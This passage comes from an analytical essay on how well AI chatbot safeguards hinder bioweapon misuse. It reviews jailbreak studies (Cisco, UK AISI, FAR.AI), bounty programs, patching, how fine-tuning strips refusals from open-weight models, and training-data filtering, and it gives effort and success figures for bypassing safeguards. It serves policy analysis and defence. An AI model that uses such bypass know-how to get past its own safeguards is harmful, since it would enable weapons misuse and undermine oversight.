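OpenAI's study comes closest to measuring the effect of safeguards. If its experts and students had been interchangeable, the safeguards would have removed about 70 percent of the uplift, because the students' increase of 0.25 is a little under 30 percent of the experts' 0.88. But the two groups differed, and neither increase was statistically significant, so the figure only illustrates the method. The laboratory trial does not settle the matter either, because its models may still have refused some requests as a result of their training, even with the classifiers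 switched off.

An experiment to measure how much the safeguards help would be expensive. If Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is right and chatbots raise the completion rate from 6.6 to 8.7 percent, a conventional test would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, and even more to measure how much of it the safeguards remove. Counting the intermediate steps that people reach, as Hong and colleagues did, needs far fewer participants. The experiment would also raise an ethical problem, because people using an unguarded chatbot would learn things that the safeguards are meant to withhold. Partly for this reason, OpenAI kept its study small. It also used a different biological agent in each of its five questions so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon from start to finish.

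Choosing a control group will also get harder. All these researchers barred their control groups from using AI, and the 2026 teams also blocked or avoided the AI summaries that search engines now show. These restrictions isolate the effect of a chatbot, but they make $p_0$ too low for anyone who can switch to another AI model after a refusal.

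## How easily the safeguards are bypassed

Apart from the uplift trials, most of the public evidence about $p_g$ comes from people who attack chatbots to test them. Getting one answer is much easier than getting help reliably, so two results that seem to conflict can both be right. In late July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and received potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons. Within days FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a test of four leading models that found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000.

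### What counted as success in Cisco's tests

Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, added a number to the *Journal*'s story: "Attack success rates hit 88%." That number comes from an earlier Cisco study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published in May, which analyzed nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks on 15 models from five companies. The attacks covered many kinds of harm, and the paper discusses no results for biological weapons. The 88.3 percent is the success rate for one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the rate was 43.5 percent. Attacks succeeded 73.4 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 24.7 percent against GPT-5.4 and 11 to 16 percent against the Claude models.

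An attack counted as a success if Cisco's data flagged it as having met its objective. Conley and Chang did not re-check the flags, and they warn readers not to treat the results as an "absolute ground-truth harm rate". The flags don't record whether an answer was accurate or complete. Some objectives were also fairly mild, since profanity was among the content types that single prompts drew out most often. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. Conley and Chang add that their results don't cover finished products with content filters, and developers rely heavily on such filters in biology.

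Cisco also has a commercial interest. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), the findings feed into the company's own AI security product, and the study concludes that protection has to move "outside the model", which is the kind of protection Cisco sells. But a developer's classifier also sits outside the model, so the conclusion supports more safeguards of that kind.

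Much less is public about the July biology test. The technology site Digital Trends calls the chatbots' responses potentially dangerous, but gives no scoring standard or number of attempts and does not say that a biologist checked the answers. The experts who judged some answers dangerously accurate were reading real users' conversations, not Cisco's. Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's AI threat research, concludes that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user, and the test does support that. OpenAI's own tests had reportedly found something similar by 2024. Developers already concede the point, so the dispute is about how much persistence it takes.

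### How much effort a universal jailbreak takes

The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks models in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of that team, gives further figures. The institute usually withholds the models' names, but the news site The Decoder reports one result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

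| Source | Target | Type of request | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unnamed model | Biology | 10 minutes, using a publicly known flaw |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unnamed model released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours, with a new jailbreak |
| Davies | One unnamed model | Biology | About 5 hours |
| Davies | The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
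| The Decoder | GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Chemical, biological and cyber | None found below about $14,000 |

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", but the gap between biology and other harms on the same model is too large to dismiss. He attributes it to the companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. That narrow focus also explains why social media is full of easy jailbreaks for models whose developers report strong protection, since the jailbreaks and the protection often concern different subjects. For biology alone, the time still ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours depending on the company. FAR.AI found an even wider spread in cost, with the most expensive model to jailbreak costing more than a hundred times as much as the cheapest. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among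 the cheapest.

Models do not seem to become much harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. In a public contest that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks ($R^2 = 0.097$). A developer that improves a model's ability in biology without improving its safeguards therefore raises $p_1$ and probably $p_g$.

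The institute describes the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours as a fortyfold increase in expert effort. Part of that increase arose because the experts could find and apply an already public jailbreak for the first model but had to invent a new one for the second. If someone had then published the new jailbreak, the second model might also have taken 10 minutes to break.

To a critic, seven hours, less than one working day, is little time to spend getting access to a system that might help with a weapon. A group like Islamic State, which spent millions a year on its chemical and biological program, could easily afford $14,000. But FAR.AI's figure is a lower limit, because its team found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models. The institute's hours are those of specialists, and it expects that a novice would need far longer, though nobody has published a measurement of how much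 longer.

### One bad answer and a jailbreak that keeps working

Someone who gets a single answer past a filter has to start again with the next question. In the months-long project that Anthropic expects, many of the questions would arise only after an earlier step had failed. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once. If each of 40 questions took an hour to get past the filter, the total would be 40 hours, and every failed attempt would give the classifier another chance to flag the account. A universal jailbreak that took 7 hours to find would cover all 40.

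Success rates per attack therefore mean different things for the two goals. Claude Opus 4.5, which gave way in about 11 percent of Cisco's multi-turn attacks, looks well protected. But if 20 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.11)^{20} \approx 0.90.$$

So it is not surprising that researchers can get something out of every chatbot, but a long project is much harder because most of the answers must be right. If each of 40 answers is independently correct with probability $r$, the chance that all of them are correct is $r^{40}$, which is about 67 percent when $r$ is 0.99 and about 13 percent when $r$ is 0.95. Real errors are not all fatal, and an expert would notice many of them, so the formula overstates the risk of failure for people who can judge what they read. For a novice, a jailbreak that makes the model slightly less accurate could ruin the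 project.

The two main sources disagree about whether jailbreaks make models less accurate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says most of the jailbreaks the company had found appeared to do so. The UK AI Security Institute says its jailbreaks extract forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards would provide it. They are probably describing different jailbreaks. Anthropic is describing everything its testers found, while the institute's team keeps working until it has a strong one. If so, degraded answers protect against people who use whatever jailbreak they come across, but hardly at all against the best attackers.

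The claim that a safeguard can be broken is much weaker than the claim that a novice can break it and get a correct, complete answer. The novice has to find or obtain a jailbreak, and it has to work on the questions the project raises. The answers also have to be right, and the novice has to recognize when they are not. Expert testers have shown that experts can find jailbreaks. The institute cautions that the compliance it measured in the 10-minute and 7-hour tests may not indicate risk, because a model's compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

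This distinction is less reassuring about trained actors, who can check answers themselves and may need only one answer. It also does not cover questions that chatbots answer without a jailbreak. The institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests directly, even in a category where they were otherwise well protected, and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study rarely mentioned difficulty with safeguards.

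### Sharing against patching

Critics have a strong reply to the figures on expert effort, which is that an expert has to find a jailbreak only once before anyone can copy and paste it. For example, the institute's testers got their 10-minute result by using a flaw that someone else had already exposed. Anthropic agrees that this is a serious problem for models without classifiers. It says that many effective universal jailbreaks are widely known and defeat the refusal training of most current models, and that attackers could fairly easily get sustained help if developers relied on that training alone.

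Anthropic argues that classifiers change the situation. Between May 2025, when it introduced stronger ones, and February 2026, it learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak against them. It calls a jailbreak publicly known if an internet search would readily find it, so one that circulates in a closed group doesn't count. The firms it hires to search private forums found none either, but Anthropic admits that they may have failed to get into the right places.

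Anthropic had expected to do worse. In 2025 it predicted that effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Even that would have given an attacker with a 100-day project 10 to 20 days of access, enough to ask dozens of questions. The forecast would have been reassuring only if attackers need help at the moment a problem comes up in the laboratory, and Anthropic says it is not confident that they do.

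Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and less for partial successes, to find jailbreaks before attackers do. More than 100 people a month have taken part on average. They sign a confidentiality agreement and try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions, and an automated system judges whether the answers are informative. Even this much testing has turned up only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, which shows that they are scarce. The program doesn't show that the classifiers would hold up over a whole project, because it uses only eight questions and an informative answer may still be wrong.

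Developers can patch jailbreaks that are reported to them. The institute's team reports what it finds and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on fixes. Anthropic says it had fixed all but the most recent jailbreak reported to it, and that many of them exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one patch may close several. But the fixes took longer than the company had hoped, and it did not say how long. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. Davies expects attackers to keep adapting and says developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

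Sharing has a cost for attackers as well, because every additional person who knows a jailbreak might reveal it. Suppose that each of $N$ holders independently has a probability $\varepsilon$ of exposing it, whether by reporting it, boasting about it or using it carelessly. The chance that it stays secret is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

If each person who knows a jailbreak has a hypothetical 2 percent chance of revealing it, a jailbreak known to 50 people has about a 36 percent chance of staying secret. Anthropic makes the same argument about black markets, where a seller would need buyers who never reveal the jailbreak, even to claim the bounty. A jailbreak can therefore help many novices briefly or a few people for a long time, but probably not both. The risk of leaks protects best against large numbers of novices using a public jailbreak and least against a small group that finds its own and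 keeps it secret.

Account bans are a further obstacle. Bounty participants attack a version of the model that Anthropic sets aside for them, while someone who probes the safeguards from an ordinary account risks losing it. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI banned accounts involved in dangerous biology conversations. A ban does little to stop someone who can open another account, as the operator in the chikungunya case did. It probably does more to deter a nervous individual using a personal account and credit card.

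### The missing measurements

The most useful experiment would test novices instead of experts. People with no experience of jailbreaking would spend several weeks trying to get a full set of answers from a well-protected model, using anything they could find online. Biologists would then grade those answers against an unguarded model's answers to the same questions, without knowing which came from where. For safety, the developer could train a classifier to guard a harmless subject of similar difficulty, although a filter built for an experiment might be weaker than the real one. If most of the novices got complete and accurate answers, the safeguards would be close to theater for anyone willing to spend that much time. If their answers were scattered or faulty, the jailbreaks that experts find would be weak evidence of what novices can do.

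Developers already hold the other important data. For each universal jailbreak, they could publish when someone first used it, how many accounts used it, when the company noticed and when the fix took effect. A jailbreak that lasts three days and reaches five people is a very different problem from one that lasts three months. Anthropic has published parts of this record, with some details removed for public safety, and has promised to discuss repair times again in its next risk report. Companies could let an outside body such as the UK institute check the full record without publishing the jailbreaks.

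Black-market prices for universal jailbreaks would also be useful evidence. If they were well over $45,000, people who found jailbreaks would have a reason to sell them to attackers instead of reporting them. Anthropic says it watches for this because it could undermine the bounty program. A high price would also suggest that working jailbreaks are rare. If the price were low, novices could already afford jailbreaks made by experts.

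## Open-weight models and less guarded competitors

Critics' most practical objection may be that someone who fails to jailbreak one chatbot can ask another. If any comparable model answers, one company's refusal changes only where the person asks, and the public is only as safe as the least guarded supplier makes it. Loosely guarded chatbots raise this problem, and open-weight models raise it even more because people can run them with no company watching.

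The argument depends on the word "comparable", since a model that answers but is much worse at biology is a poor substitute. Let $p_w$ be an attacker's chance of success with the best model that will answer. Someone who meets a refusal and switches still has that chance, so the safeguards on the stronger model can remove at most

$$p_1 - p_w.$$

If a model that will answer is as good as the one that refuses, the refusal achieves nothing against people who switch. If the willing model is far behind, the refusal still leaves them with weaker help.

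In the spring of 2026, a person whom ChatGPT turned away could apparently have found similar written expertise behind weaker safeguards at another company that keeps its models on its own servers. That April, SecureBio ran a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on its virology troubleshooting test. The model scored 52 percent, the highest result SecureBio had recorded, and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. The only earlier model to outperform all of them was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI later found to be one of the cheapest leading models to jailbreak.

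### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combines the results of many tests into one index. For each day, it counts back to the latest date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

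For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That put it just above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. The leading companies do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

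Estimates of the lag for particular skills are mostly longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyberattack skills and includes a warning not to infer anything about other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists figures for cyber skills and for reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source | Skill | Lag of open-weight models |
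|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |

None of these figures is for biology, and there are reasons to expect biology to differ from the general index. A model can gain many points on an index through mathematics and programming without learning any virology. Developers may also deliberately leave biology out of an open model. More speculatively, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may explain why Moonshot's newest model is weak at cyberattacks. If open-weight developers do train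 partly on closed models' answers, refusals would leave gaps in their training data, and the lag would be longest in the most heavily guarded subjects, though nobody has shown this for biology.

A weaker model that answers every question may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that often refuses. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions on SecureBio's test about especially dangerous pathogens, though it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered.

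The most direct biology comparison is more than a year old. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, and the copy performed about as well on average as o3 on four SecureBio tests. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than an open-weight model from DeepSeek. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months before gpt-oss, so the result is consistent with Epoch AI's general estimate. But the test covers only one model, and OpenAI did the training itself while wanting to release that model.

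### What a lag of a few months is worth

Suppose closed models gain a dangerous ability and open-weight models match it $L$ months later. If attackers make $N$ attempts a year, spread evenly, safeguards can affect about $N L / 12$ of them before the ability is available to everyone. In the earlier invented example, safeguards were worth $100 million a year, so with a four-month lag they would be worth about $33 million in total for that ability. A patient attacker could also wait for the open-weight version. The protection is then lost permanently, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

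But closed models keep improving, so by the time one ability is freely available, the companies have newer ones to guard. At any moment, their safeguards cover roughly the last few months of progress. Guarding the last 8 points on the index matters little if freely available models can already take a novice most of the way to a weapon, but it matters a lot if only the best closed models can.

Participants in the uplift trials used models from mid-2025, such as o3, which scores 147.3 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download from January 2026, scores 148.2. If it is as capable in biology as its overall score suggests, a novice can now get about as much help from a free model as the trial participants got, which was a large gain on written questions and little measurable gain in the laboratory. Strict safeguards on a model no better than o3 would now do little to stop anyone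 willing to switch to a free model. The case for safeguards on the newest models depends on claims like Anthropic's that Fable 5 offers help unavailable elsewhere.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people would use them through a hosting company, which could keep records. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the leading models within a year. Someone who wants no company to see the conversation may therefore have to accept a longer lag behind the leading models. Price is unlikely to deter anyone. UK AISI calculated that one long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

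UK AISI also sees the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers have equally good free ones. This works less well for biology, because a new vaccine or a law on DNA screening usually takes much longer than four months, whereas a software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days.

### Why the safeguards come off

Once someone downloads a model, its main remaining protection is refusal training, which hides what the model has learned without erasing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers had consistently undone existing protections within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the model.

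OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss shows how little of the model's safeguards remained after further training. The released model scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained a copy by rewarding it for complying, the copy refused almost no unsafe requests, kept its general ability, and scored above the experts' baseline on those questions.

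Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his group concluded from this weakness in 2023 that releasing more capable open-weight models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, however well the developer had safeguarded the models. In their exercise, participants posed as attackers and asked two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, openly malicious questions about obtaining a pandemic virus. The ordinary version usually refused. Further training had removed the other version's refusals, and it gave some participants nearly all the key information.

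The essay *Propaganda or Science* objected that this experiment, too, had no control group with a search engine. A member of the team accepted this and agreed that the experiment did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk. The researcher still defended the claim about future models, arguing that a capable model works as a cheap expert tutor. Critics replied that the experiment contributed nothing to an argument about future models. They also noted that the participants did not have to do any laboratory work.

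The group proposed mandatory insurance against catastrophes. Critics saw this as a disguised ban, since few people would have released free software in 1995 if the law had required them to insure it against disaster.

The critics were right that the experiment showed only that the model's refusals could be removed, not that its answers helped, because it compared a model that refuses with the same model after it stopped refusing. But the team was also right that later open models would be much better. Llama 2 scores about 113 on Epoch AI's index, nearly 40 points below Kimi K2.6, so the 2023 result is almost no evidence about the open models of 2026.

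### Leaving the dangerous text out

If further training can always bring hidden knowledge back, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this by training models from scratch on text with and without weapons-related biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. The strictest version of the filter discarded all of them, about 8 percent of the training text. A milder version, used in the final stage of training, passed them to a small classifier and kept those it labeled harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

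The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without containing it. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original set. The researchers removed questions that models could guess without reading them, and tested some answers without showing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance when the alternatives were hidden, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

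The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about weapons-related biology, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behavior. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the models did not reliably become harder to misuse, perhaps because a model doesn't need precise facts to be offensive.

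Filtering leaves a serious gap, because a filtered model still answered questions well about the relevant passage when the team supplied it. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of such material, prevented this, but none of the models withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it without help. That is reassuring only if the main danger is that a chatbot supplies information, because a filtered model can still explain a passage it is given.

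The experiment also used small models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, that were not competitive with other open models of that size. None could hold a conversation, let alone troubleshoot an experiment. The 10,000 training steps are not a high barrier either, because anyone equipped to run 100 can probably run more. The team thinks good training data would be harder to get, since the public question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

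OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company filtered out hazardous text and cut several biology datasets by about half, then compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability and kept the full amount. The two performed about equally on biology, which suggests that partial filtering does little to weaken a model's performance on the subject. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because a model can still learn a subject from half of the available texts.

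Filters are also a common safeguard on specialized biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, and chatbots may help people undo them. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists this as one way general AI agents change the risk. If so, a closed chatbot that refuses to help undo the filters partly protects other developers' open models, at least until free AI agents are good enough to undo them.

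### Testing a misused version before release

Most developers of open-weight models had judged safety by how often the released version refused. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker would not use the model as released. OpenAI therefore simulated an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. The company removed the model's refusals, trained it on biology problems, and taught it to use a web browser more effectively.

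On OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting version of gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the others. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's threshold for "High" risk is meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats, and the company had judged o3 to be below it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and judged gpt-oss to be below the threshold too. On most of the biology tests, the card also reports, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

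Developers can use that comparison to make the weakest-supplier argument, that releasing a model adds little risk if an equally good one is already freely available. OpenAI gave the rival models no extra training, so its test probably underestimated them, which would overstate the added risk. But the test may also have underestimated the danger, because the training data were limited, the tools were simple, and people can keep improving their methods for as long as copies of the model exist.

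Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could each look harmless but together reach a dangerous level. If every developer accepted a gain of 2 points over the best existing open model as marginal, four releases would cover the 8-point gap that Epoch AI measured, and none would have failed the test. A developer can avoid this only by also setting an absolute limit, as OpenAI did with its "High" threshold.

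Leading open models tested in 2026 had few effective safeguards, at least against cyberattacks. UK AISI reports that refusals barely affected its tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work either. In a joint test, however, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 was significantly less capable than the leading closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

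### Dropping the safeguards or extending them

The weakest-supplier argument shows that one company's safeguards protect less when other companies have none, but it doesn't establish whether that company should drop its safeguards or the others should add them. Dropping them would give attackers the newest abilities immediately instead of months later. The argument does support relaxing safeguards for help that free models already give equally well, which would also spare legitimate researchers some refusals. A developer would need good tests of the free models' biology abilities to know which help qualifies, and this would change every few months.

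Safeguards are easier to extend among closed services because there are few of them and each can add classifiers without changing its model. If several models are about equally good at biology, strengthening safeguards on the least protected one does more to hinder people who switch between models than further strengthening the best protected one. Jailbreaks would still exist, but switching would no longer be the easy option. It would also matter less that intermediary platforms can pass refused requests on to a more permissive model.

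For open-weight models, extending safeguards requires filtering the training text, testing a misused version, or not releasing the most dangerous models. Each option has drawbacks. UK AISI notes that open models let people keep their data private, build on a version that no company can withdraw, and do safety research that requires access to the model's inner workings. Safeguards for specialized biology models are further behind. Axios reports that developers often release new ones without the basic safety assessments that are standard elsewhere in the life sciences.

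Rules in one country would also leave much of the problem unsolved. The open models that led these comparisons in 2026 came from three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, so an American or British requirement would not bind the developers whose models a blocked user is most likely to try.

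## Do refusals stop only attackers who would have failed anyway?

Even if every developer in every country blocked the same requests, critics could still make the selection argument, which holds that the blocks stop the wrong people. On this view, someone who gives up when a chatbot declines a question would also give up when their first dish of cells died, so refusals stop only the less persistent would-be attackers, who were harmless anyway.

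"Would have failed anyway" can mean that a person would have failed without a chatbot, or that the person would have failed even with one. Refusals matter most for people who fail without a chatbot but might succeed with one, because uplift is the chance of success with a chatbot minus the chance without one, and their chance without one is close to zero. The argument that refusals stop only attackers who would have failed anyway works only if their chance with a chatbot is close to zero too, and the history of failed attacks can't show that. Aum Shinrikyo's failures are evidence about the chance of success without a chatbot, since nobody had a capable one in the 1990s.

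### Whether an assistant changes who can succeed

Defenders of the safeguards reply that a capable assistant changes who can succeed. A would-be attacker with a biology degree might be able to keep cells alive but not work out why the next step keeps failing. This person would fail alone, might succeed with good advice, and may never have tried to jailbreak anything. If there are many people like this, refusals stop the attackers whom a chatbot would have helped to succeed.

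Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a hacktivist, several loosely connected criminals and a state spy who each ran hacking campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators. The company's investigators no longer treat the sophistication of an attack as a reliable sign of who is behind it. But a hacker who receives working code has little left to do, whereas someone who receives a correct laboratory protocol still has to do nearly all of the work.

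*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest essay by an anonymous biologist on cremieux.xyz, argues that more intelligence does little to speed up biology because researchers still have to learn from slow experiments on living things. If so, the assistant enables few people to succeed who would otherwise have failed. But the essay's main example is drug discovery, where nobody knows the answer in advance. Someone trying to recreate a known pathogen needs far less discovery, so the bottleneck is more likely to be technique and troubleshooting, which a tutor might help with.

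The best evidence on complete beginners is still the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A few untrained people finished its central tasks, which is some evidence against the strict claim that refusals stop only people who would have failed anyway, although someone else had stocked the laboratory. The trial also weakens the case for safeguards, because the chatbots of mid-2025 did not visibly raise the number of people who finished.

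Newer systems may help a different group. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a team at RAND has been exploring whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, lower the expertise needed to make a weapon. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefense newsletter, expresses a longstanding concern less about a total beginner with a chatbot than about someone smart enough to have an agent adapt specialized biology software, and describes that scenario as badly understudied. Such a person would probably also be good at getting past refusals, which supports the critics' case.

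### Do jailbreaking skill and laboratory skill go together?

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the people who could do the laboratory work are also the people who can get past a refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people want to make a weapon, that 200 of them could get past a chatbot's safeguards, and that 50 of them could do the laboratory work if the chatbot helped fully. If the two abilities are unrelated, about 10 of the 50 can get past the safeguards and refusals stop the other 40. If all 50 are among the 200, refusals stop none of them. In general, the share of dangerous people whom refusals stop is

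$$1 - P(B \mid S),$$

where $S$ means that a person would succeed with the chatbot's help and $B$ means that the person can get past its safeguards. The selection argument amounts to the claim that $P(B \mid S)$ is close to 1. Measuring how many people can jailbreak a chatbot does not test this, because the figure is 200 in both versions of the example.

People who can get past a chatbot's refusals may also be more likely to succeed at building a biological weapon, because patience, money, free time and the ability to read technical material help with both. In RAND's 2024 exercise, the extra team that was skilled at jailbreaking also wrote the best attack plan. This was only one team, and it only wrote a plan, but the result is consistent with general resourcefulness helping with both tasks.

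Jailbreaking also takes different skills from laboratory work. It relies on words and software, while laboratory work depends on clean technique and on noticing when something looks wrong. Many people who share jailbreaks online could not maintain a cell culture for a week, and many excellent virologists have no interest in the weaknesses of chatbots.

The case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian bomber whom Brent and McKelvey discuss, shows that people without credentials can be dangerous. But he was extremely persistent, and it is hard to imagine a chatbot's refusal stopping him.

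Nobody has published a direct measurement of whether refusals stop only people who would have failed anyway, though one would not be difficult. Researchers running a laboratory trial could give each participant a few hours with a chatbot that refuses to discuss some harmless subject, record who gets past the refusals, and see whether those people also do better at the lab work. Volunteers may differ in temperament from someone who wants to kill thousands of people, but the result would still be better than the present guesswork.

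The number of people in each group matters as much as the overlap between their skills. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* proposes a way to estimate attack risk from capability test results, using historical cases, expert judgments and the base rates of similar events. It notes that experts disagree widely about how seriously to take lone attackers. If there are almost no lone attackers, refusals aimed at them do little, even if the selection argument is wrong.

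### What happens when other barriers go up

The selection argument assumes that an inconvenience stops only people without serious intent. Researchers have tested versions of that assumption outside AI and have often found it wrong.

Some of the clearest numbers come from suicide prevention. In the early 1960s, the gas supplied to British homes contained carbon monoxide and accounted for more than 40 percent of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually switched to gas without carbon monoxide. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew's *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988) reports that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were rising in most other European countries. The fall of about 2,000 is close to the roughly 2,300 gas suicides in 1963, so few people seem to have turned to another method.

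A refusal is a much weaker measure than removing a hazard from every home. A closer parallel is the British government's 1998 limit on how much of a common painkiller shops could sell in one pack, which could not stop a determined person. Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2013 that England and Wales had 765 fewer deaths from that drug over the next 11 years than expected from earlier trends, a 43 percent reduction. The people the rule saved were in real danger, even though a small obstacle was enough to protect them.

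Criminologists have studied the same problem under the name of displacement. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting, such as better locks or cameras. Of the 574 observations of what happened to crime elsewhere, 26 percent showed displacement and 27 percent showed the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the protected targets. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

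The 26 percent is a share of observations, so it does not mean that a quarter of burglars went elsewhere. Evaluators also look for displacement mostly in nearby places and over short periods, and can miss offenders who change methods entirely. Still, the review is good evidence that blocked people don't always find another way. If a share $d$ of blocked people get equally good help elsewhere, the safeguards keep $1-d$ of their value against the people they block, so even 80 percent displacement would leave a fifth of it.

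A biological attack differs from these cases because it takes planning. A suicidal crisis often passes, and a person who survives it may never try again. Much of the crime that locks prevent is opportunistic. Someone who has decided to build a weapon has months to look for another chatbot, so a delay of two hours hardly matters. Evidence about terrorism supports the worry that attackers will find another route. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking, and that fortifying embassies reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations of officials outside them.

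Planning can also make people more sensitive to obstacles, because a long project runs into many of them and each one adds time in which somebody might notice. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, repeatedly interrupted its work for fear of a police raid. Many people who ask a chatbot a dangerous question have probably not committed to anything. A refusal may reach them while the idea is still vague, when they behave more like the people in the studies of impulsive acts.

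What a blocked person does instead also matters. Someone who gives up on biology and plans a shooting may do terrible harm but cannot start a pandemic. The terrorists Enders and Sandler studied mostly changed targets and tactics, so their results are better evidence about the total number of attacks than about whether safeguards reduce the chance of the worst kind.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains the most detailed public record of what determined users do after a refusal. It describes five groups of users whose biology work worried the company. All were working scientists who had concealed that they were in regions where Anthropic does not offer its services. None used the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

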